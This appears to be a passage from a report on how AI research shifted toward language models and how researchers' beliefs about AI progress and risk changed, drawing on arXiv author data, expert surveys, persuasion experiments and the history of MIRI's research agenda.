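*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, covering everyone who posted a computer science paper to arXiv in 2021 (155,620 people) or 2025 (308,583). It sorts the 2025 authors into those who had also posted in 2021, those who had started before 2021 but posted nothing that year, and those whose first paper came after 2021. It splits credit for each paper equally, so each author of a four-author paper gets a quarter. Multiplying the number of people in each group by their average output gives the group's share of the papers.

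| Authors active in 2025 | People | Share of people | Papers per person | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New since 2021 | 203,928 | 66% | 0.33 | 44% |
| Returning | 36,574 | 12% | 0.49 | 12% |
| Continuing | 68,081 | 22% | 0.99 | 44% |

The continuing authors were barely a fifth of the people but wrote as much as all the newcomers combined. Their output per person was 41% higher than in 2021. Of the roughly 2,500 people credited with more than four papers' worth of work in 2025, nine in ten had been active in 2021.

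These shares limit how much of any change in computer science after 2021 can count as conversion under this report's first formula, which weights each group by its share of the later field. If no continuing author used language models in 2021 and all of them did in 2025, conversion would contribute 22 percentage points to the rise in the share of people using them, or 44 points to the rise in the share of papers. If all the returning authors had converted too, the limits would be 34 and 56 points. The true contribution must be lower, since some continuing authors already used language models in 2021 and others never have. The limit comes from the make-up of the later field, so it doesn't apply to the second formula, which measures how far the stayers themselves changed.

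The limit is also looser than it looks, because the 203,928 newcomers were new only to one section of one archive. About three quarters of the people who first posted there between 2010 and 2024 had already published something elsewhere. Among the 2024 newcomers whom Li and colleagues could trace in DBLP, an index of computer science publications, 44% already had a formal publication in the field. If the same were true of all the newcomers, about 63% of 2025 authors would have had some earlier record in computer science, though part of that record would date from after 2021. People who were publishing anyway have also become more likely to post preprints, which accounts for some of the apparent influx.

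The 87,539 people who posted in 2021 but not in 2025 may not have left the field either. Some may post again, since the 36,574 returning authors would have looked like leavers in 2021. Others may have continued the same research at companies that publish less. Movva and colleagues found that the combined share of language model papers from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta fell from 19.3% before 2023 to 13.0% in 2023. An engineer who spent four years training language models at such a company without publishing would count as an exit despite being highly committed to the new approach.

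#### Newcomers and their co-authors

Li and colleagues also offer indirect evidence on whether newcomers arrive with their own ideas. They traced people who first published in computer science between 2010 and 2022 and found that about 91% did so with a co-author who had already published in the field. Of these newcomers, 71% published again within three years, compared with 52% of those whose whole team was new.

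Most entrants therefore learn the work from someone already doing it, so many may have entered because a mentor switched to language models. Finding out how often this happened would require sorting the co-authors' earlier papers by method, which Li and colleagues did not do.

### Who moves into AI

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, followed people who were already in computer science. They sorted papers from 1990 to 2025 into AI, systems and theory, and labelled each author in each year by the subfield in which that person had published most. They counted a move whenever an author's label changed from one active year to the next. Of the 918,862 moves, 53.81% ended in AI.

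About 494,000 of the moves were into AI. The other 424,000 ended in systems or theory, so at least 70,000 more moves went into AI than out of it. These figures count moves, not people, so a researcher who alternates between two subjects is counted each time the balance of their work shifts. The moves also span 36 years, and the AI category includes older subjects such as fuzzy logic and route planning for robots, so only part of this long drift towards AI concerns language models.

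Lu and colleagues then estimated who was most likely to move from systems or theory into AI. The estimated probability peaks at "age 31.8" and at the 82nd percentile of prior status, meaning a person's average rank by number of papers in earlier years. They conclude that the typical migrant is a moderately established researcher in mid-career.

The age is misleading because the supplement defines it as academic age, the number of years since a person's first publication. Somebody who first published at 25 would reach the peak at about 57, which is past mid-career. According to the main text, late-career researchers do not retool, but in this model the likelihood of moving rises with experience for about three decades, other things being equal.

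The model also includes the number of years a person has spent in their current subfield, which in practice often rises along with their career experience. Each extra year in the subfield lowers the odds of moving by about 18%, while an extra year of experience, ten years into a career, raises them by only about 5%. If a systems researcher keeps publishing on systems, their odds of switching therefore fall by about 13% a year. Older people who move are more likely to have changed subject before than to be lifelong specialists who changed their minds.

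Researchers' odds of moving into AI rise with status up to the 82nd percentile, where they are about 56% higher than at the very bottom, and then barely fall. At the very top, they are only 2% lower than at the peak. When Lu and colleagues measured status by citations instead, the estimated odds never fell. It is safer to conclude that researchers of fairly high standing were more likely to move into AI than those of low standing. All these factors together explain only a small part of who moves.

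#### Why successful machine learning authors stayed put

This seems to contradict Bao and colleagues, who found that prolific machine learning researchers stayed closest to their earlier work. But the two studies, which share two authors, measured different kinds of movement. Someone who dropped kernel methods for deep learning would show a large change in the study by Bao and colleagues but none in the one by Lu and colleagues, because both subjects are AI. Researchers already in AI could not be counted as moving into it, while a successful theorist could make that move and keep their reputation.

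The kind of success that mattered also differed. In machine learning, recent output did more than standing to keep people near their old subjects. Lu and colleagues found an effect of status, but they also found that people were less likely to switch subjects in years when they published a lot. They compared different people rather than different years in one person's career, so well-established people could move more often than others and still each move in a year when they published little.

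Neither the eminent nor the experienced were especially reluctant to move into AI, which again counts against a simple version of Planck's principle.

### Does convergence use up the next idea?

Lu and colleagues focus mainly on how this movement affects the field. They argue that new methods come from recombining existing ideas, and that a dominant method removes both its rivals and the variety of ideas from which researchers would have built its successor. Their example is neural networks, which survived for decades as a minority pursuit.

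The first kind of evidence is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 when a few keywords account for nearly all uses. For computer science it stayed flat until 2017 and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. The second treats each noun in the abstracts as an idea, which is born when it becomes established and dies when it drops out of regular use for three years. The number of living ideas grew after AlexNet and again after the Transformer. Each time it later fell below the plateau of the fitted curve, and the shortfall was larger after the Transformer. Structural biology shows a similar rise and fall after two of its own breakthroughs, so the pattern is not unique to a field with so much industry funding.

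The keyword result is fairly convincing evidence that attention narrowed. The noun counts are weaker evidence, because renaming a topic, as when expert systems became "business logic", looks like one topic disappearing and another emerging. The latest dip is the least certain, and Lu and colleagues say that the period since 2022 is too short for a definite claim.

They also worry that efforts to handle the flood of papers will narrow the field further. Several conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more. In a simulation, Lu and colleagues gave 5 of 100 scientists ten times the usual number of submissions. When the link between submitting and reviewing is strongest, those five hold about a third of the reviewing weight, before reviewers are matched to subjects, and accepted papers cluster around their tastes. But the simulation weights a paper's distance from the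 reviewer's taste seven and a half times as heavily as its distance from the author's expertise, which stands in for quality. The result follows largely from that choice, and Lu and colleagues present it as an illustration, not a forecast. Li and colleagues view the policy more favourably, because a field that gains authors also gains potential reviewers.

Convergence may be a sign of a working paradigm. Kuhn thought that researchers make detailed progress because they stop arguing about foundations. Sharing a few models also has practical benefits. Gururaja and colleagues heard that new students now become productive in a few weeks instead of six months, and that researchers can check and reuse one another's code far more easily. A hundred groups may well achieve more by improving one good method than by each working on its own.

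Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient. They argue that a field can and should keep alternatives alive while exploiting its current paradigm, because nobody can tell in advance which neglected idea will matter. This seems right, but it leaves open how much variety is enough. Alternatives can also survive outside AI, as neural networks largely did through the 1970s, in psychology, neuroscience and engineering departments. Other subjects may have less room for alternatives now that newcomers are taking language models into so many of them.

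The number of papers outside the dominant approach can also rise while their share falls. In 2025, the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied accepted about 16,000 papers without a language model keyword, more than their total for any earlier year. Many of those papers probably used language models anyway, as the gap between keywords and full text suggests, so this is an upper limit on the work outside the dominant approach. Even so, a minority approach in a field of this size can have more people working on it than all of neural network research had in the 1980s. These studies don't show that work on alternatives has fallen far enough to delay a successor.

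## How AI researchers' stated beliefs about progress and risk have moved

Language models took over much of AI research, but using one in a paper doesn't show what a researcher thinks of it, so surveys are needed to find out. Most survey teams question a fresh sample of researchers each time, which again makes it hard to tell whether people changed their minds or were replaced. Suppose 40% of a field expects human-level AI by 2050 in one survey, and 60% does in the next. A fifth of the researchers could have changed their minds, or nobody could have, if half of them left and 80% of their replacements already held the new view.

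A panel survey, in which the same people answer the same questions again later, avoids this problem. But it includes no newcomers to the field and loses anyone who stops replying, and its members may think harder about the questions than their colleagues do. It is most useful alongside a new sample from the same period.

### Three surveys of machine learning authors

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known series of surveys that draw a new sample each time. It emails people who recently published at leading machine learning venues and asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the first, from 2016.

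| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Even chance that machines beat humans at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of the same | 9% | 14% | 9% |
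| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. The first report on the 2022 survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), put that year at 2059.

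With response rates this low, people who worry about AI might have been more willing to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives reasons to think this made little difference. The team wrote to authors individually, paid them, and didn't mention risk in the invitation. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5% for human extinction or a similar outcome. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote the FAQ.

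The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. In 2023, half the respondents were given probabilities and named the years by which they expected high-level machine intelligence to be that likely. Their answers put a 50% chance 17 years away. The other half were given years and estimated the probabilities, and their answers put a 50% chance 34 years away. Asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the date by 69 years, though the two questions seem to describe nearly the same event. The dates therefore deserve little trust. A change between two surveys with identical wording is better evidence, because any bias from the wording should affect both.

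The date by which AI researchers expect human-level AI stayed put for six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a suspicion, based on limited data, that forecasters place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. If researchers were doing only that, the date would have moved one year later every year.

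#### Could turnover explain the jump?

The expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, very probably mostly because researchers changed their minds. The pool of conference authors changes quickly, but turnover would have to be extreme to explain the move. If half the pool was new in 2023 and the other half still expected 2060, the newcomers would have needed to expect it in about 2034, only 11 years away, treating the dates as simple averages. AI Impacts had also widened its sample from two venues to six, but respondents from the original two held much the same views as the rest.

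Between the two surveys, researchers came to expect advanced AI much sooner. The obvious cause is ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. In the same period, many prominent researchers signed public letters warning about AI, one of which compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war, but these warnings do not seem to have persuaded the field. The median estimate of risk stayed at 5%, and the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%.

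Between 2016 and 2022, by contrast, the expected date hardly moved, but the share wanting more priority for safety research rose by about 19 points. The field grew fast over those six years, and most of the 2022 respondents had probably not been publishing at these conferences in 2016. The rise may reflect the views of a new generation, a change of mind among the older one, or both, and surveys that draw a new sample each time can't settle which. In 2023, seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was, so Planck's claim that views change through generational turnover gets no support on this point.

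### Asking the same people again

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) is the one published case in which a team surveyed a fresh sample of machine learning authors and earlier respondents at the same time. The team wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016 and matched individual replies from 49 of them to compare their views in 2016 and 2019. It also surveyed authors from the 2018 conferences, of whom 296 gave usable forecasts.

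In the fresh samples, with the 2016 answers recalculated by a common method, the date for an even chance of human-level AI moved only from 2058 to 2060. Among the 49 returning researchers, it moved from 2062 to 2076. Zhang and colleagues note that with so few people, a shift of that size could easily be chance. If it was real, experienced researchers had come to expect human-level AI much later, while the field's average barely changed because newcomers gave earlier dates.

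The new respondents may also be more cautious than their forecast suggests. Zhang and colleagues asked them about an easier target, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. Researchers should expect an easier target to be reached sooner, yet the new respondents gave a slightly later date. In 2022 AI Impacts also re-invited people from both earlier surveys to build a second panel, but its report on that survey contains no panel results.

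#### A panel of experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members include AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions. In the summer of 2025, and again nine months later, the institute asked them how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who replied both times.

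| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

These shifts in the averages are small, but many individual answers moved further, in both directions. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

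The panel gives no direct evidence of why people changed their views. The models improved a lot during those nine months, and people who read more of the news could also have read more of the arguments. The superforecasters moved furthest, but they also started lowest.

### Whether the forecasts kept up

Even if researchers change their views in response to what AI systems do, they may not change them enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier round of LEAP, in which the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a hard set of programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a recent version of the test, about five years earlier than the median expert expected, although later scores could be lower because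 the problems change over time.

In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel how long a software task the best model could complete, with 80% success, by the end of the year. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, and before it closed, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was most of the progress the experts had expected over eight months.

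Some groups did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecast was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. Its participants were typically junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI soon and feared the consequences. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the participants underestimated the growth in companies' revenue and overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI. Their accuracy on benchmarks is some evidence for their view of the pace of progress, but it doesn't test whether their fears are justified.

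In these scores, the researchers resemble the psychologists who moved their views towards the results of replications, but by less than the evidence warranted. Members of a field can change their minds every year and still fall further behind if their subject changes faster than their views do.

### Debating the arguments

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to change people's views through argument. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, its researchers found that superforecasters put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at a median of 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people whose views were much further apart for an "adversarial collaboration", in which people on opposite sides worked together to find the source of their disagreement.

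Half of the 22 participants were "concerned" specialists in relevant subjects, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The other half were "sceptics", mainly superforecasters, who put it at 0.12%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The gap was still that wide after weeks of reading and discussion.

The journalist Dylan Matthews, in an article that Ethical Psychology reposted, reasonably concludes that the disagreement does not come from a lack of information or of contact with the other side, since the participants had plenty of each. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that some of the sceptics did see a real chance of catastrophe over the next thousand years. Part of the dispute was therefore about how soon it might happen, which further arguments about the danger of advanced AI would not resolve.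 The institute also chose people with firm and opposite views, who are the hardest to move, and 22 of them can't represent AI researchers generally.

### Field's experiment with short readings

Field (2025) ran a more direct test on researchers in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailing 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, along with about 100 doctoral students and some personal contacts. Of the 111 who answered, about two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that Field had also joined.

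The participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with nine statements such as "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field had built the statements from objections that AI experts raised in 42 earlier interviews. The software then gave each person one of four short texts at random, which took less than five minutes to read:

- part of an essay by Stuart Russell on why a capable system with the wrong objective would be dangerous;
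- part of "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning about new technologies in general by the computer scientist Bill Joy;
- part of *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which tells a dramatic story about the near future;
- a *Wired* article on preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction and served as the baseline.

Eighty-seven people stayed to rate the statements again afterwards. On average they became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the dramatic text did no better than the magazine article. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, but it did not detectably change their answers.

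Field's experiment had only about 22 readers per text, too few to rule out a useful effect. If a person's two sets of answers normally have a correlation of 0.8, a text would have had to move its readers about 0.6 points further than the *Wired* article for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Academics and safety researchers began 1.7 points apart on whether people overstate catastrophic risks. A text that closed a fifth of that gap in five minutes would be remarkably persuasive, but the experiment would probably have missed it.

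Field also found that people who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were less likely to think the risks overstated, and suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Only 21% of participants knew fairly well what "instrumental convergence" meant (the idea that systems with very different goals will all tend to seek things like self-preservation). But the correlation between familiarity and scepticism was weak (−0.23), and causation could easily run the other way, since people who find the subject alarming go on to read about it. The null result from the readings fits that explanation somewhat better than Field's.

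Some readers objected to the kind of evidence. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said the text extrapolated naively from a graph. Field cites earlier interviews with about 100 AI experts, which found that machine learning researchers prefer technical material written by other machine learning researchers. Researchers may also discount what critics write because they think the critics misunderstand the research. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55% thought that people's worries about AI came largely or almost entirely from such misunderstanding.

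Public debates also tend to reach people who are already worried. Before an event at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median answer was about 50%, ten times the median answer that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

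### Misjudging what colleagues believe

Researchers may also adopt an approach because they think everyone else believes in it, and they can be badly wrong about that. In mid-2022, before ChatGPT, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed language researchers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asking for their own opinions and their guesses about their colleagues' opinions. The main analysis covered 327 people, about 5% of the researchers they wanted to reach. One question was whether simply scaling up existing methods, with the computers and data likely to exist this century, would solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues agreed, but only 17% of respondents did.

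The survey took place three or four years after BERT, when nearly half of new papers in the field cited it. The respondents presumably inferred their colleagues' views from their work. A student who judged opinion from the papers would have concluded that the field had accepted the case for scaling, and might have joined in without hearing the doubts that most researchers privately held. Michael and colleagues also found that respondents underestimated how many of their colleagues thought linguistic structure important.

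Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) found a similar but weaker pattern in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. They asked 582 AI researchers when AI systems would be able to feel or perceive anything, and to guess what other researchers would say. The guesses tended to be earlier than the actual median forecasts, but were accurate when the question asked for a year instead of a probability.

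LEAP deliberately has experts predict their colleagues' views. Panel members estimate when more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people. The median expert put an 80% chance on this happening before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. A panel member who expects the technology in 2035 but thinks colleagues will dispute it for a decade should answer 2045. The answers therefore reflect both beliefs about AI and beliefs about how slowly other experts will accept that the technology exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) drew complaints for presenting a similar question as a plain probability, and the institute changed the wording of its report.

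By the winter of 2024–25, after two years of using chatbots, researchers still did not agree that the systems were intelligent. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers, mostly academics, in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields. More than 80% named generalisation, adapting to new situations and reasoning as requirements for intelligence, and choices varied little by field or career stage. But only 29% thought current systems intelligent, and for each of those three abilities, more than half said the systems lacked it. The 16% who named building intelligent systems as a research goal were more likely to think current ones qualified. Their goal may have shaped their view of current systems, or the reverse.

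### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. They had similar expertise and saw the same systems, but in 2023 Hinton and Bengio became more worried about the dangers of AI, while LeCun did not.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. He told *Wired* that PaLM, one of Google's language models, had given a clear explanation of a joke he had invented. PaLM was also far simpler than a brain, which undermined his assumption that software would have to become as complex as the brain to reason like a person. He gave *MIT Technology Review* another reason, that thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it at once, which people cannot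 do. He could have made this argument decades earlier, but it seems to have become important to him after a model impressed him.

Bengio told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that human-level AI might arrive within years or decades. He and others had previously thought it was decades or even centuries away. He had known the arguments about risk before ChatGPT but had not acted on them. In an essay that August, he wrote that it is psychologically difficult for researchers who have devoted their careers to AI to accept that their work might do great harm. His account is a recollection, but it is more credible than most because it is unflattering to him.

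LeCun told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of a takeover came from projecting human nature onto machines, and that people would not build a system they knew to be unsafe. Field cites him as putting the risk at effectively zero. He has also argued that language models lack an understanding of the physical world and cannot plan, so making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. A quarter of respondents to AI Impacts' 2022 survey also gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, and most of the researchers whom Højer and colleagues surveyed shared his doubts about current systems. In keeping with those doubts, he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds models of the physical world. He had been in a minority before, when vision researchers dismissed neural networks, and turned out to be right.

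Hinton, the oldest of the three, changed his mind at 75, when LeCun was 62. Three people are too few to show anything about age. All three based their views on how soon human-level AI would come mainly on what the models could do, but LeCun inferred much less from the models' fluent language than the other two did.

### Argument or demonstration

Seeing systems work has changed researchers' views on when advanced AI will arrive more than argument has. Their expected date moved 13 years earlier during the period when ChatGPT appeared, while short readings had no detectable effect and weeks of organised debate left a 20-percentage-point gap. The comparison is rough because nobody has taken a random sample of researchers, shown half of them a new capability and given the other half an argument.

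Beliefs about risk are harder to explain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. On that view, anyone who comes to expect faster progress should become more worried. In 2023, machine learning authors came to expect faster progress but did not become more worried. They may have found a helpful chatbot reassuring, or they may not have known why people thought advanced AI might be dangerous. Hinton and Bengio already knew those reasons, and ChatGPT and its rivals made them urgent. Many of the researchers in Field's survey had never learned them, so they would have taken a better model only as evidence that AI was improving quickly.

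## How AI safety researchers have changed agendas

Many of the doubts that researchers expressed in those surveys concern AI safety research, which is technical work on making AI systems do what people intend and on preventing serious harm from them, including harm from future systems more capable than people. Much of it deals with alignment, the problem of giving a system aims that match those of the people it serves. Safety researchers often publish their reasons for dropping an approach, so their statements can show things that paper counts miss. Safety papers are also hard to count. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, from a Georgetown University project that tracks research, notes that the field has no authoritative journal, no category of its own in the main archives and no accepted standard for what belongs in it.

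### Does the field have a paradigm?

Researchers often call alignment "pre-paradigmatic", borrowing from Kuhn. *Pre-paradigmatic*, by the agent theory group Dovetail, gives the usual meaning, which is that researchers broadly agree on which problems need solving but not on a set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress on them.

People sometimes contrast alignment with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. New papers in complexity theory usually prove one of a few familiar kinds of result, such as a faster algorithm or a limit on how fast any algorithm can be, and anyone trained in the subject can explain how the result relates to the field's larger questions. Alignment researchers, however, may disagree about whether a paper concerns alignment at all. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), annotators read 497 alignment papers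 and marked 69 as having no clear account of what the system was supposed to be aligned with.

Others reply that the label "pre-paradigmatic" fits the field as a whole better than its parts. Researchers share methods and can divide up the work within interpretability, which studies what happens inside trained networks, and within scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Some critics doubt Kuhn's scheme because its main support is his own set of historical cases. Others worry that a field will build bad assumptions into its paradigm if it settles on one too early. One participant in *Conversation about paradigms* complains that people use the term without agreeing on its meaning, and that most of them haven't read Kuhn. This researcher once wanted the field to acquire a paradigm, but now wants it to become able to build one, find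 its faults and build another.

Distinguishing paradigms from research agendas resolves much of this dispute. Safety research has several agendas, some with their own tests, but no paradigm that covers them all, so researchers can give up an agenda even if no rival has beaten it. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the first in a series of annual surveys of the field, criticizes the lack of common knowledge about "what is abandoned and why".

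### MIRI gives up on theory

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit that did much to start the field, has reversed itself more than once. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

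From 2013, MIRI's main research programme was Agent Foundations, which sought a mathematical theory of agents. A chess program can treat the board as separate from itself, but an AI acting in the real world is part of that world, is much smaller than it, and may have to reason about its own future decisions. The researchers wanted a theory of reasoning that allowed for this. One result, logical induction, describes how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved.

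In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) described the purpose of the institute's work of this kind as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten, Soares was confused about how infinity plus eight could still be infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. A twenty-year-old today can avoid that confusion because later mathematicians worked out clear concepts and passed them on. Soares thought the concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" were still confused in this way, and that AI developers would need clear versions before they built anything very powerful.

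MIRI saw little point in improving existing systems because Soares expected an advanced AI built on the same principles to be too opaque to align, even if reliability improved greatly. In 2017 MIRI began looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights by which neural networks learn. It wanted a method whose workings would be transparent from the start, and its engineers wrote software to test ideas. MIRI kept most of the results private.

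#### Two years from confidence to failure

In November 2018 Soares wrote that nobody on the project expected it to die soon. In December 2020 he reported in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

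The decision rested on the judgement of a few people who knew the project well. No experiment had contradicted the theory, and in 2018 Soares had acknowledged that, for the time being, people would have to judge progress mostly by abstract argument, with little support from demonstrations. Outsiders could not check the decision because so much of the work was unpublished. The insiders reached their verdict partly because they thought advanced AI might arrive before research at this pace could be useful. They might have been satisfied with the same progress if they had expected to have another fifty years.

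Kuhn held that scientists rarely abandon a paradigm until they have another to replace it, but MIRI's leaders gave up their programme while remaining just as pessimistic about everyone else's. They said their next steps probably wouldn't resemble what was popular elsewhere. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the 2017 work, and others began different experiments.

#### From research to politics

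The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, and in 2023 it chose policy and public communication. Its leaders gave two reasons in the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. First, they had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. Second, they had gained hope that governments might act. Non-specialists had reacted more sensibly than MIRI expected to Yudkowsky's *TIME* article calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs, Hinton and Bengio had spoken publicly about the danger, and the Senate majority leader had opened a forum by asking attendees for their probability of doom.

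Both reasons, better AI systems and a newly receptive public, are changes in the outside world and do not show that the mathematics was mistaken. In 2018 Soares quoted a MIRI board member who described the institute as leaving politics and outreach mostly to others. By 2024 its stated objective, in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development.

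Lisa, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a footnote to the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. She wanted more experimental work aimed at regulators and decision-makers in the laboratories, and less reliance on philosophical arguments addressed to the public. A commenter on the same document thought MIRI's leaders had inferred too much from their own failure. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever formed an original approach to the problem, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest, and then someone without that commitment quickly developed special relativity. By this argument, the failure of a few like-minded people is weak evidence about whether the problem can be solved. This is a fair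 objection to the claim that theory is hopeless, but a weaker one to the claim that theory will come too late.

The researchers still working on Agent Foundations at MIRI left and kept their agenda. MIRI's June 2024 newsletter announced that the team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers, because Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected such work to produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or sponsoring it as a separate group. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he was getting back to the questions he thought most important, though he had no funding yet.

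The institute changed because its leaders changed their views, theorists left and new staff joined. MIRI's end-of-year update for 2024 describes a year spent largely on hiring and training for its communications and governance teams. At the end of 2025, according to MIRI (2025), the communications team had about seven full-time members, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and the institute still supported a small amount of technical alignment research. Soares and Yudkowsky published a bestselling book that year, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI, and the institute's latest posts in autumn 2026 were about policy and public debate.

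The change took about five and a half years, from Soares's confident account of the research to the theorists' departure. It took two of those years to lose faith in the 2017 projects and more than two to find something else to do.

### From theory to experiments on trained models

MIRI's theorists were a small group, but theoretical work like theirs was once central to alignment research. Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, collected the field's writings and used a program to sort them by subject, without giving it categories in advance. The program found five clusters, and the study concluded that the field was growing quickly and had grown out of theoretical work. A forum version of the study, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, describes the theoretical cluster, "alignment foundations", as insular. Most of its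 articles appeared on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, and a few authors wrote an unusually large share of them. The cluster had little connection with the more applied ones.

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched the center's map of the whole scientific literature for safety work within machine learning. They covered three areas: robustness (how systems behave under unusual or hostile inputs), interpretability, and reward learning (in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback). CSET reports that eight clusters of papers contained a significant amount of such research.

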